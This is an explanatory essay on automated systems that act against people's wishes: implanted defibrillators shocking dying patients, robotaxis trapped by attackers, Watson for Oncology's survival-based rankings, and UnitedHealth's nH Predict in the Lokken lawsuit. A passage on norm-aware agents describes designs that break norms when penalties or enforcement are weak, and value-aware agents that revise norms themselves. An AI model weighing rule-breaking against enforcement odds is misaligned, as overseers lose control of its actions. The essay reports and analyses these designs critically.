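# Automated medical and traffic decisions that go against people's wishes, and agents that reason about norms

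## Wishes, norms and automated decisions

Automated systems in medicine and transport now make decisions that doctors, nurses and drivers used to make, and some of those decisions go against the wishes of the person they affect. This raises the ethical and legal question of when a person's wish should settle what happens to them and when something else may override it. On the engineering side, some computer scientists propose giving machines an explicit store of social, legal and ethical standards, so that a program can reason about them instead of following one instruction in all circumstances.

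Nathan Goldstein, a palliative care physician in New York, began to study implanted defibrillators because of a patient he saw as a resident in an emergency department. The man was dying of lung cancer and had planned to die at home with his family nearby. His defibrillator, a device that detects a dangerous heart rhythm and gives a shock to correct it, kept firing as he died. He ended his life in a busy emergency room, in a lot of pain, as Goldstein recounts in Relias Media's *Are you talking to patients about deactivation of their ICDs?*

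In January 2026, Doug Fulop and two other passengers were riding through San Francisco in a driverless Waymo taxi when a man blocked the car, punched its windows and yelled that he wanted to kill them. They called the company's support line, but the staff said they would not direct the car away while someone stood close to it. About six minutes passed before the man moved far enough away for the car to leave, according to *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Star.

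Both machines did what their designers built them to do. The defibrillator treated an abnormal rhythm, and the car stopped for a person nearby.

### What a person wants, and how others know it

A stated wish is what a person has said, signed or signalled that they want or refuse. An inferred preference is an estimate of what the person would want, made from their past choices and known values or, if a computer makes it, from data. A person's best interests are what would be good for them, whether or not they want it. Suppose a woman with pneumonia refuses a ventilator. Her daughter, who watched her fight through earlier illnesses, believes she would accept one if she were thinking clearly, and her doctors expect her to recover fully if she does. Her stated wish is to refuse the ventilator, but her daughter's inference and her best interests both favour accepting it.

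The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out the standard order of priority in medical ethics for such cases. If the patient can decide, doctors must defer to the decision. If not, they first look for instructions the patient left in advance. If there are none, a surrogate tries to work out what the patient would have decided, a standard lawyers call substituted judgment. The surrogate relies on the patient's best interests only when there is too little information to do this.

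In English law, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires that anything done for a person who cannot decide be in that person's best interests. The decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, among other things. The Act does not define "best interests" because, according to its official notes, it covers such a wide range of decisions. An inferred preference that would settle the matter under substituted judgment is therefore one consideration among several in England. A programmer told to "respect the patient's preferences" would have to ask which of the two schemes the hospital follows.

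Whether a refusal must be respected usually depends on whether the person has decision-making capacity. Under the English test, a person lacks capacity for a particular matter if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision by any means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* divides capacity into choice, understanding, appreciation (grasping what the facts imply for one's own life) and reasoning. In both accounts, capacity depends on the decision at hand, so the same patient may be able to choose between two care homes but unable to weigh up an operation.

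There is less agreement on how much proof a doctor needs. English law assumes that patients have capacity unless someone shows, on the balance of probabilities, that they lack it, and an unwise choice is not enough to show this. In the 2010 *HRS Expert Consensus Statement on the Management of Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices*, Lampert, Hayes and colleagues, a group of cardiologists, lawyers and ethicists, also warn against presuming that patients who reject advice lack capacity. But they want clinicians to require greater proof of capacity when the consequences are graver. The two standards could well give different answers for a drowsy patient who refuses a life-saving treatment.

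Informed refusal is the counterpart of informed consent. A capable patient may refuse any treatment, including one that keeps them alive and one they agreed to earlier, and a clinician who continues anyway commits battery whatever the intention, as Lampert and colleagues explain. A patient's wishes can change within days. I.M. Matters' *A patient finds that his treatment is worse than the disease* (2008) describes a man of 78 who consented to a defibrillator in intensive care, received several medically appropriate shocks, and then asked the staff to turn it off because the shocks had made him a "nervous wreck". If a system had stored his consent on the first day, its record of his wishes would have been out of date by the end of the week.

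An advance directive records a person's wishes for a time when they can no longer decide. It may name a surrogate or give instructions, and the second kind is often called a living will. In England, a valid and applicable advance decision to refuse treatment has the same effect as a refusal made at the time by a patient with full capacity. Philosophers disagree about how much authority these earlier decisions should have. Their usual example is a woman who prized her intellect and refused in advance to have her life prolonged if she developed dementia. She now has dementia and enjoys gardening and music. Ronald Dworkin would follow her earlier decision because she was able to govern her own life then and no longer is. Agnieszka Jaworska replies that a patient who still values things keeps her authority over how others treat her, even if she needs help to act on those values.

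The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only out of a belief that it will do them good. Overriding a wish is often called paternalism even when it doesn't meet this definition. A soft paternalist would hold back a man about to cross a damaged bridge only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, while a hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he does know.

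Neither of the opening cases fits this definition well. Waymo's policy on people standing near the car presumably exists to protect those people, so the usual arguments against paternalism do not apply to it. Fulop's complaint must therefore be about how the company divides risk between a passenger and an attacker. The defibrillator has no beliefs about anyone's good, and the clinicians around the dying man may never have asked whether to switch it off.

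### Norms, values and conflicts between them

A norm is a social, legal or ethical standard that requires, permits or prohibits an action in given circumstances. To write a norm for a machine, computer scientists break it into parts. *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language* (2021) lists several, including the addressee who has to fulfil the norm, the condition that activates it, the condition under which it expires, and its type. Some norms also carry sanctions. For example, a hospital rule may require nurses to begin resuscitation when a patient's heart stops. The nurse is the addressee, the cardiac arrest activates the obligation, and the return of a pulse ends it. Somebody has to add an exception for patients who refuse resuscitation, because the rule as written doesn't include one.

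A value is something a person or group holds to be good, such as privacy, safety or independence. Values supply the reasons for and against following a norm. *Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference between values and norms with a phone app that shares its user's location. Frank, a student, has promised his mother that she will always know where he is when he is away from home. His uncle Harold, who values privacy, forbids Frank to reveal Harold's whereabouts publicly. When Frank and Harold meet in Times Square, posting their location publicly would keep Frank's promise to his mother but violate Harold's prohibition. Messaging only his mother satisfies both norms, though Frank loses some of the recognition he enjoys from posting.

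A normative conflict occurs when two norms each demand an action and nobody can obey both. Suppose a taxi operator adopts one norm that a car must never move while a person stands against it, and another that a car must carry its passengers away from violence. The two norms conflict if an attacker leans on the bumper. Ajmeri and colleagues also describe conflicts involving values, such as when a norm conflicts with something the user cares about, or when two people affected by the same action rank their values differently. They consider compliance a weak test of ethics, since an action can satisfy every applicable norm and still be unfair to someone.

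A stated wish has force only when a norm supports it, and that support differs a good deal between medicine and transport. A patient who refuses a treatment is protected by a legal prohibition on touching people without their consent. A passenger who begs a car to drive on has no doctrine as old or as clear to rely on, and the passenger's wish must be weighed against traffic law and the safety of anyone in the road.

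### From patients' rights to agents that hold norms

The medical side of this vocabulary dates from the second half of the twentieth century, when informed consent developed in response to widespread paternalism among physicians and researchers. In 1976 the Supreme Court of New Jersey recognised Karen Quinlan's right to refuse continued ventilator support, and in 1990 the US Supreme Court confirmed in the Cruzan case that patients may refuse life-sustaining treatment, including feeding tubes. Computer scientists became interested in norms through systems in which many programs share an environment and need to coordinate. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews designs including "deliberative normative agents", which can choose to violate a norm in specific contexts, and an architecture called NoA, which labels actions as forbidden but leaves them available.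 *The heart of the matter* (2019) brought the two traditions together by applying patient autonomy, informed consent and capacity to the design of technology, using a fictional heart patient as the test case.

In this literature, an agent is a program or robot that perceives its surroundings and acts on them to achieve its goals. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) sorts agents by what they can do with norms.

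A norm-unaware agent has no representation of norms, and something outside its reasoning makes it comply. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) distinguishes two methods of enforcement. Regimentation makes violations impossible, as a speed limiter does on a lorry. Regulation leaves violations possible but penalises them, which works only if the agent can take penalties into account. Designers can also build the norm into the agent's behaviour as a fixed rule that applies whenever its condition holds, without weighing the particular case. From the outside, the defibrillator and the robotaxi both appeared to behave this way.

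A norm-aware agent stores norms explicitly and uses them, along with its goals, to decide what to do, including whether to comply. According to Kampik and colleagues, the decision depends on how well the norm fits the agent's goals, the penalty for breaking it and the likelihood of enforcement. They do not list the wishes of a patient or passenger as a factor. If the penalty were small enough, such an agent could break a norm that protects a person's refusal as readily as one that obstructs it. Whether the agent's freedom to break norms benefits the person depends on the goals and norms its designers give it.

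*Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) describes a design in which a human controller sets how strictly an agent complies with norms and can change the setting later, for example from a norm-abiding mode to a riskier one during an urgent rescue. The design is a prototype for simulation, meant to show policy makers how agents with different attitudes to compliance would act.

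A value-aware agent can do everything a norm-aware agent can, and can also help make and revise norms by considering which values they support. This is useful because norms become outdated. Kampik and colleagues argue that designers of open, always-on systems cannot anticipate every eventuality. For example, the norm that a car stops for anyone near it protects pedestrians, but hostile people have learned to use it to trap passengers. A norm-aware agent can only obey or disobey this norm, while a value-aware agent could propose an exception for attackers. An operator would presumably want a human to approve the change first, and Kampik and colleagues concede that much work on human oversight remains.

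### Four points at which a wish is lost

An automated system can go against a person's wish for four reasons: nobody collected the wish, somebody collected it but the system did not use it, a rule outranked it, or a person or program misread it. Any of these can lead to an unwanted shock or a stationary car, and each needs a different fix.

The simplest case is a wish that nobody has asked about, which is common with implantable defibrillators. Among the hospices that responded to Goldstein's American survey, 97 percent admitted patients with the devices, but only 20 percent had a question on the intake form to identify them. In the Netherlands, according to a study cited in *Implantable cardioverter defibrillators at the end of life*, 35 percent of deceased patients had discussed switching theirs off. The conversation also tends to come late. *Shifting paradigms in ICD tachytherapy deactivation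 in the final phase of life* (al Jaff, Egorova and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 1,606 deceased patients at a Leiden hospital. Doctors had turned off the shock function before death in 42 percent, and in a third of those cases they did so on the last day. These figures do not show how many patients wanted the shocks to stop. English law also gives little protection to a wish the clinician does not know about, since a clinician who treats a patient is liable only if satisfied that a valid and applicable refusal exists. More sophisticated reasoning in the device would not help in these cases, because it would have no information about what the patient wanted.

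Sometimes a patient's wish is on record but doesn't affect the device. Lampert and colleagues note that few patients discuss deactivating their implanted defibrillators until the last days of life, even among those with "do not resuscitate" orders. The order is in the hospital chart, but the defibrillator responds to heart rhythm and works as before unless a clinician reprograms it. The order is also imperfect evidence of what a patient wanted for the device, since it need not cover implanted defibrillators and some of these patients may have wanted to keep theirs active.

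A robotaxi case from May 2026 is also hard to place. Two men smashed the windows of a Waymo with Sherman Watson inside, and remote support declined his request to move the car, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026). *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that for about ten minutes Watson could neither sound the horn nor get the car moved. Neither account explains why support declined. If the staff were applying the policy that Fulop encountered in January, then a rule took priority over Watson's wish, and the case belongs with Fulop's.

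The distinction matters in practice because if a system has no way to receive a person's wish, someone can add one, and few people would object. But if a rule overrides the wish, someone has already decided that another consideration matters more, and changing the outcome means arguing against that decision, which may be a good one. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, whose Waymo stood still in Los Angeles while five men on e-bikes banged on its windows, told a reporter that a human driver might have panicked and made things worse. Medicine also has accepted cases, such as the American legal requirement that minors have blood transfusions even if their religious beliefs forbid it.

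The last of the four is misreading a person's wishes. *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (The Star, 2026) describes Ditto Kasendar, who was riding home late from a party when Los Angeles firefighters opened the door of his robotaxi and asked if he was OK. Kasendar had made no request, and a sleeping passenger looks much like an unconscious one. Written wishes can be just as hard to interpret. When an advance directive is vague, the patient's proxy has to judge how it applies. Barzun (2023) argues in *Alzheimer's, Advance Directives, and Interpretive Authority* that the proxy may then make a fresh evaluation of the patient's life as a whole, including the life with dementia. That is a difficult task for a relative, and it is hard to see how a designer would specify it for a machine.

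## How medical systems come to act against patients

Medical systems differ in how directly they act on a patient. An implanted defibrillator gives a shock without anyone approving it at the time. Watson for Oncology, a program that IBM sold to cancer hospitals, ranked treatments and left the choice to doctors and patients. nH Predict, owned by the American health insurer UnitedHealth, estimates how long someone will need nursing care after leaving hospital. Patients' families allege that the company used these estimates to stop paying for that care. None of the three systems takes the patient's wishes as an input, although people can still consider them at other points.

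### How an implanted defibrillator works

A defibrillator relies mainly on the time between heartbeats, which it measures from electrical signals picked up by a lead inside the heart. An interval of 300 milliseconds corresponds to 200 beats a minute. Whoever programs the device sets one or more rate thresholds, which divide fast rhythms into zones, and chooses a treatment for each zone. *Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific* describes one manufacturer's method, in which the device keeps the ten most recent intervals and labels each one fast or slow against each zone's threshold. Treatment depends on how many are fast. Further checks, such as whether the shape of the signal matches the patient's normal beat, help distinguish dangerous rhythms in the lower chambers of the heart from less dangerous ones that start higher up.

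An implantable defibrillator (ICD) that waits longer before treating a fast heart rhythm gives fewer unnecessary shocks but leaves a dangerous rhythm untreated for longer. In *A Cumulative Electrical Risk Score Is Associated with Appropriate ICD Therapy*, clinicians programmed the devices to record rates between 170 and 200 beats a minute without treating them. Above 200, treatment began once 30 of the last 40 intervals between beats were that short, which takes about nine seconds. Above 250, they chose a shorter wait because the patient's circulation might fail.

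The device can treat a fast rhythm in two ways. It can briefly pace the heart faster than the abnormal rhythm, which is painless and ends about 90 percent of ventricular tachycardias (fast but organised rhythms), according to Sjöblom's Swedish doctoral thesis, *Primary prevention defibrillators in clinical practice* (2014). In 1 to 3 percent of cases, the pacing speeds the rhythm up instead. The device can also deliver a shock of 500 to 700 volts. Ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping, always needs a shock, and some tachycardias do too, according to Resuscitation Council UK's *Deactivation of implantable cardioverter-defibrillators towards the end of life* (2020).

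An implanted defibrillator can work correctly and still give an unnecessary shock. *Inappropriate ICD Shocks* describes a 62-year-old man whose defibrillator detected twelve fast intervals in a row and began to charge. The fast rhythm stopped by itself during charging, but the device delivered the shock anyway. His doctors found no malfunction in the device or its lead.

None of these measurements shows whether the patient wants a shock or whether a shock would do lasting good. *Device deactivation should be discussed when goals of medical care change* points out that in terminal illness a dangerous rhythm may be part of the failure of several organs, and a shock can then cause suffering without reversing the illness. The device receives much the same signal from a patient with hours to live as from one who could recover and live for years.

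A patient's wish therefore has no effect on the device unless a clinician changes its settings, even when the chart contains a do-not-resuscitate order. Someone has to notice that the patient has a defibrillator, ask about it and arrange for a specialist to come. Gerstenfeld, in *Are Implanted Defibrillator Therapies Deactivated at End of Life?*, gives several reasons why this often doesn't happen. The cardiologists who implant the devices are seldom involved in end-of-life care, general physicians may not know that the patient has one, and patients may not know that it can be turned off.

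Turning off a defibrillator is simple. A member of the pacemaker or arrhythmia team reprograms it at the bedside, with the consent of the patient or the patient's representative. This is painless and does not cause immediate death, and the team can reverse it if the patient's goals change. Most defibrillators also work as pacemakers, and they continue pacing the heart after defibrillation is turned off. Gerstenfeld adds that the manufacturer's representatives can turn off defibrillation at a patient's home if the attending physician orders it.

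In an emergency, staff can tape a ring-shaped magnet to the chest over the implanted defibrillator. This disables the shocks while the magnet stays in place, but the device still needs to be formally deactivated afterwards, according to MedIndex's *ICD deactivation towards the end of life*, guidance for British clinicians. These magnets are kept in emergency departments and pacemaker clinics, so they are of little use to somebody dying at home. Foley's *Toward a Less Painful Death* retells a nurse practitioner's account of a man in home hospice care who received 33 shocks while dying in his wife's arms. Apparently nobody had discussed deactivation with him.

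### Shocks in the last days of life

Goldstein, the palliative care physician whose dying patient received repeated shocks in an emergency room, went on to study how common such deaths were. In 2004 Goldstein, Joanne Lynn and colleagues published a study of 100 patients with defibrillators who had died, based on reports from their next of kin. The Center to Advance Palliative Care's press release *Annals of Internal Medicine Says Physicians Rarely Discuss Defibrillator Use* (2004) reports that more than a quarter of the patients had received a shock in their last month, and 30 percent of those, about eight people, had received one in their last minutes.

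Doctors had discussed deactivation in only 27 of the 100 cases. In 21 of those 27, the patient or family decided to turn the device off, mostly in the last days, hours or minutes of life. This suggests that many of the other 73 patients would have made the same choice if asked, but the evidence is weak because doctors may have raised the subject mainly with people who already seemed ready to stop treatment.

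In 2014, Kinch Westerdahl, Sjöblom and colleagues examined recordings from implanted defibrillators instead of relying on relatives, who can misremember and may not have been in the room. Sweden requires doctors to remove the devices after death, and 26 pathology departments contributed 130 from patients who had died between 2003 and 2010. The researchers recovered heart recordings from 125 of them; the other five had flat batteries. Investigators who did not know the patients' details then judged whether each shock had been appropriate.

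Sjöblom reports that 97 of the patients still had their defibrillator's shock function switched on, and that 31 of them received shocks in their last 24 hours of life. Ten of the 31 received more than ten shocks each. There was evidence, such as signs of pain or stress, that 39 percent of the 31 had noticed the shocks. Only four patients received inappropriate treatment. In nearly all the other cases, the device had correctly identified a rhythm it was designed to treat, so better detection would have spared very few patients.

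In the same study, 65 patients had an order not to resuscitate, and about 42 of them still had an active device. Ten received shocks, including one who had 42 in the last hour of life.

These patients were at unusually high risk, since about 82 percent had received their device after surviving a dangerous rhythm. Al Jaff and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to the larger group who now receive one as a precaution. In American and Swedish studies from 2004 to 2015, 3 to 32 percent of patients had shocks in their last 24 hours, which puts the Swedish result at the top of the range. A later Dutch study, cited in *Implantable cardioverter defibrillators at the end of life*, found that 9 percent had shocks in their last month. The lower figures probably apply better to most patients with a precautionary device.

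Defibrillators have stayed active after orders not to attempt resuscitation in Japan as well as in Sweden. *Deactivation of implantable cardioverter defibrillator in Japanese patients with end‐stage heart failure* followed 51 patients, of whom 39 had such orders. Twenty-seven of the 39 kept an active device, and five patients received shocks after the order. One patient had decided on deactivation but received a shock just before staff carried it out, and died three hours later. Everyone knew this patient's wish, and the shock happened only because of the delay in carrying it out.

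At the Leiden hospital that al Jaff and colleagues studied, doctors turned off the shock function before 7 percent of deaths in 2006 and 59 percent in 2022, but nearly all of the increase came before 2015. A rate of 100 percent is not realistic, because some deaths come without warning and some patients want to keep the protection. Doctors had turned off the shock function in 59 percent of patients who died of cancer but in only 45 percent of those who died of heart failure. Patients with heart failure often deteriorate and then recover, so it is hard to tell which decline will be the last.

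Professional guidance now recommends discussing the deactivation of an implanted defibrillator much earlier. The Dutch cardiology association's 2013 guideline recommends that doctors raise it before implantation, at follow-up visits when the patient's health changes or the battery needs replacing, and when the patient enters palliative care. The American consensus statement by Lampert and colleagues requires a cardiologist who is unwilling to turn off a device to find a colleague who will. *The discontinuation of implantable cardioverter defibrillator shock therapies*, a consensus guideline from the British Heart Rhythm Society, notes that non-cardiac teams frequently look after these patients and may know little about the devices.

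Battery replacement seems the most promising of these occasions. In Leiden, 11 percent of the patients had surgery to replace their device in the last year of life. The team treating each of them knew about the defibrillator and could reprogram it.

A hospital could automatically deactivate a patient's defibrillator when a doctor signs an order not to resuscitate. This would prevent some unwanted shocks, but it would also remove protection from patients who refuse chest compressions but still want the device to treat a sudden arrhythmia. In Goldstein's study, six of the 27 discussions did not lead to deactivation. An automatic prompt to ask the patient would avoid both errors if someone responded in time.

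### Watson for Oncology and patients' values

Critics objected to Watson for Oncology, although it had no physical contact with patients. The program extracted clinical details from the patient's medical record, including age and sex, the type and stage of the cancer, test results, family history and other illnesses. A doctor checked these details and could add to them. The program then searched more than 300 journals and 200 textbooks for relevant evidence, and combined what it found with training from oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York.

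The system listed treatments in three colours, with green for recommended treatments, amber for ones to consider and red for ones it did not recommend. It ordered them by statistics on disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer returning. Doctors could open links to the supporting literature and look up side effects such as vomiting and anaemia, but side effects did not determine the order.

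Rosalind McDougall, an ethicist at the University of Melbourne, argued in 2019 that this threatened shared decision-making, in which a doctor contributes medical knowledge, the patient contributes goals and values, and they choose together. Suppose two women have the same tumour and the same test results. One wants to live as long as possible. The other is a violinist who would give up some months of life to avoid a drug that could numb her fingers. Watson would have given both the same ranking. McDougall was concerned that the ranking depended on a value, long survival, that the patient had not chosen. She was also concerned that nothing in the program encouraged doctors or patients to notice this, so they might assume the ranking was objectively correct.

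McDougall thought that patients' values should shape the ranking from the start. She anticipated the reply that the violinist can tell her doctor about her fingers once the list is on the screen, but she thought that a patient who can only react to a finished list has a smaller role. She proposed "value-flexible" design, in which a system can take in each patient's values and rank the options accordingly. She cited as a precedent an urban planning simulation whose designers had to deal with groups in open conflict. They let each group state what mattered to it and evaluate the alternatives on that basis, instead of building one group's priorities into the program.

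Ezio Di Nucci, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, raised three objections. His first, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, was that McDougall confused artificial intelligence with machine learning. He reserved the term "AI" for machines that imitate human abilities, and classed Watson as a tool for computations too large for a human. The distinction does little to weaken her argument, because a ranking by survival leaves out the violinist's fingers whatever the technology is called.

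Di Nucci's second objection was that McDougall underestimated personalised medicine. He argued that, with enough data, machine learning could take account of patients' differing values better than overworked oncologists do, and that a general argument about medical AI should not depend on the limits of one version of one company's product. This is a fair point about what such systems might become, but it does not answer her criticism of Watson. He also comes close to agreeing with her, because a program that took in each patient's values would be value-flexible.

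Di Nucci's last and most serious objection is that Watson only offered evidence and advice, while the doctor and patient still made the decision. Respect for autonomy, he argued, requires the patient's involvement only in that decision. He added that doctors have always presented options in some order of preference, so any worry about this applied long before computers were involved, and an algorithm might even be more neutral than a doctor. He concluded that including the patient's point of view in the calculation could make the advice worse, since it would be harder to understand and no longer purely medical.

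That conclusion fits poorly with his second objection, where he counted the ability to include patients' values as one of machine learning's strengths. It also assumes that a purely medical ranking exists. The number of months a treatment adds and the proportion of patients it leaves with numb fingers are both medical facts, but to rank treatments, somebody has to decide how many months are worth how much numbness. Watson's designers made that decision by ranking treatments on survival. Di Nucci's separation of advice from decision would work better for a program that listed each treatment's expected survival and side effects without ranking the treatments.

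McDougall replied in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019) that Di Nucci had made her sound more alarmed than she was, since she had described opportunities as well as risks. Much of their remaining disagreement was over an empirical question, how far a ranked list steers the people who read it. The ranking does little harm if patients with strong preferences regularly choose a treatment from lower down, but what it measures matters a great deal if they nearly always take the top option.

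Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, proposed a way to assess Watson's effect on patient autonomy. Using the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's account of autonomy, they separated two possible effects. The way the program presents its results could affect decisional autonomy, roughly a person's ability to reach their own decision on good grounds. The way it produces knowledge could affect practical autonomy, the ability to carry out one's decisions. To estimate the overall impact, they borrowed a measure from research on patient decision aids, the leaflets and programs that help people choose between treatments. This measure, called value-congruence, is the extent to which a patient's choice agrees with what the patient says is important.

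A trial could test McDougall's worry by asking cancer patients to rate the importance of living longer, avoiding particular side effects and spending less time in hospital. Half the patients would then discuss their options with a doctor who had Watson's list, and half with a doctor who did not. If fewer choices in the first group matched the patients' ratings, the worry would have some support. The researchers would need to collect the ratings before anyone saw the list, because patients might otherwise adjust them to fit the recommendation. Their choices would then match their ratings even though the program had influenced both.

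In 2022 IBM sold much of its Watson Health business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm. Entering a patient's values has since become technically easier, because a doctor can tell a general-purpose language model that the patient plays the violin and fears losing feeling in her fingers. The doctor still has to have asked her. Even then, the violin may appear in the model's answer without changing the recommendation, so the test that Debrabander and Mertes proposed is as relevant to these models as it was to Watson.

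### nH Predict and the end of paid care

When an algorithm decides coverage, the patient usually wants more care. That wish has much weaker legal support than a refusal of care, because patients can't require an insurer to pay for a nursing home simply by asking. They can demand only the coverage that their plan and the law promise, but an algorithm can still wrong them by ending care they were entitled to.

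nH Predict applies to patients who leave hospital still needing rehabilitation or skilled nursing. UnitedHealth acquired it in 2020 by buying naviHealth, a care management company, for more than $1 billion. According to reporting by the health news outlet STAT, the program compares details such as a patient's age, diagnosis, living situation and physical function with the records of millions of earlier patients, and projects how long the patient will need care. The output is an estimated length of stay with a target date for discharge.

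An estimate of this kind can be accurate and still make a bad deadline. Suppose half of all patients like a certain woman recover within 17 days. Then 17 days is a good estimate for planning her care, but if the insurer stops paying for all such patients on that day, the half who take longer to recover will lose their cover too early. Whether this happens depends on what the staff do when a patient has not recovered by the projected date.

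InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts STAT's report that internal documents set a goal for clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected. For a 20-day estimate, 1 percent is less than five hours. If managers applied the goal to each patient, the estimate effectively set the discharge date, no matter who signed the decision. If they applied it to an average across many patients, staff could have kept a slow-healing patient longer, but to meet the goal they would have had to offset the extra days with shorter stays for others.

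In November 2023, the families of two deceased members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans sued the company. In these plans, private insurers provide Medicare, the federal health insurance that mainly covers older people. The case is named after the estate of one of the members, Gene Lokken. According to the complaint, Lokken was 91 and recovering from a broken leg and ankle when the insurer stopped paying after 19 days of therapy, and his family paid for his care until he died about a year later. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict algorithm to override the judgement of patients' own doctors.

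The best-known figures in the case are the plaintiffs' allegations that more than 90 percent of claim denials and more than 80 percent of prior authorisation (approval before treatment) denials were overturned on appeal, as Zachary (2026) reports in *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*. In response to online posts in September 2026 describing an AI with a "90% error rate", Potter (2026) explained the history of the case in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*.

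The alleged reversal rate of at least 90 percent covers only denials that somebody appealed, so it doesn't measure how often denials are wrong. According to the complaint, about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals, of which 18 or more would succeed. Nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980. On these numbers alone, the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from under 1 percent to nearly all of them.

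The figure could overstate or understate the share of denials that are wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which would make denials in general look worse than they are. But someone who is very ill, confused or without family may have a strong case and be unable to pursue it. Some appeals may also succeed because a doctor sends records the insurer had not seen, so the original denial may have been reasonable given the information available. To measure the error rate, an independent clinician would have to review a random sample of all denials, including those no one contested.

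UnitedHealth says the program does not make coverage decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that ran naviHealth, told Becker's that staff use it "as a guide" to inform providers and families about the help a patient may need (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The spokesperson said that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit. Di Nucci drew the same distinction between advice and decision in his philosophical defence of Watson, whose users were free to ignore its advice. Whether the distinction holds in the Lokken case is a question of fact that depends on how free the staff were to depart from the program's estimate.

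In February 2025 the judge narrowed the case to much the same question, dismissing most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them but letting the contract claims go ahead. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The court could examine whether the company had kept to this without ruling on whether any patient had needed more care. The plaintiffs could therefore win without proving that any estimate was wrong, if they show that the program made decisions the company had promised to leave to people.

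Since then the two sides have mostly fought over documents. UnitedHealth asked the court to divide the process into stages, but the judge refused, finding that this would cause delay and duplication. On 9 March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) largely granted the plaintiffs' request for internal records. The order covered at least part of six of the seven categories requested, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* reports that the company then obtained an extension to 29 April, explaining that some of the records went back nearly nine years.

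The case was still at the pre-trial stage in the autumn of 2026. In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence for a class action, which would allow the families to sue on behalf of other members. The plaintiffs want to recover, among other things, the extra amount that members paid for insurance that did not deliver what it promised. By August UnitedHealth wanted to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which prevents courts from second-guessing prices a regulator has accepted. The plaintiffs object in *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that the company knew about this part of their claim for months and raised the defence too late. An earlier timetable, the court's *Scheduling Order* (2025), had work on trial experts continuing until April 2027, so a trial before the middle of that year is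 unlikely.

A federal rule that took effect in 2024 requires Medicare Advantage insurers to judge medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. Before an insurer denies care for lack of medical necessity, a physician or other health professional with relevant expertise must review the decision. The agency that runs Medicare addressed programs like nH Predict in guidance from February 2024. An insurer may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will stay, but it may not end the patient's care based on that prediction alone. The rule does not list the patient's own preference among the factors to consider, though that preference may influence what the physician recommends.

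Since January 2025, California law has allowed only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The law would probably not have helped the Lokken family even if they had lived there, because federal law exempts Medicare Advantage plans from most state regulation.

Rules of this kind ensure that a person takes part in the decision, but they cannot by themselves make that person independent of the program. A reviewer with a heavy caseload and a target tied to the algorithm's estimate could read every file and sign every denial, yet almost never disagree with the algorithm. The records UnitedHealth has to produce may be more informative on this point than the wording of any rule, if they show how often its staff kept paying for the care of patients who had not recovered by the projected date.

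## How vehicles come to act against passengers and drivers

Unlike a dying patient, who cannot tell a defibrillator to stop, a robotaxi passenger can speak to the company at any point in the journey. Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, gives its passengers a touchscreen, an app and a support line. A passenger's request can still fail, because neither the passenger nor the person who takes the call can drive the car.

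### Who can move a robotaxi

Software steers and brakes the car and picks the route. Waymo's *In-car features*, a help page, lists buttons for starting the ride, contacting support and pulling over. Passengers can also adjust the seats, windows, temperature and music, but all other controls are off-limits. When a passenger presses "Pull over", the software looks for a safe spot before stopping the car. In Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*, Waymo pointed out that passengers can alter the car's course by changing the destination or adding a stop in the app.

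A company spokesman said in The Washington Post's *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted* (2024) that support staff can make the same changes if a passenger asks, but cannot choose which streets the car takes. Stephanie, a tech worker, was riding home in a robot taxi with her sister one night in November 2024 when several young men began following them in another car, honking and yelling. A human driver could have turned off to avoid leading the men to her home. Stephanie did not know how to change the car's path, and the 911 dispatcher said they could not send police to a moving vehicle. The men gave up when she was a minute from her house. She could have entered a police station as her new destination, but she would have had to think of that while frightened.

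Waymo also has remote assistance agents, who respond to requests from the driving software. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies about such staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff can only advise the software, not drive a lorry remotely. Waymo's reply describes a similar arrangement. When the software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a pool of agents. One of them responds within seconds, for example by suggesting a path around an obstacle. The software controls the car the whole time and can reject the suggestion. It often resolves the situation before an agent responds.

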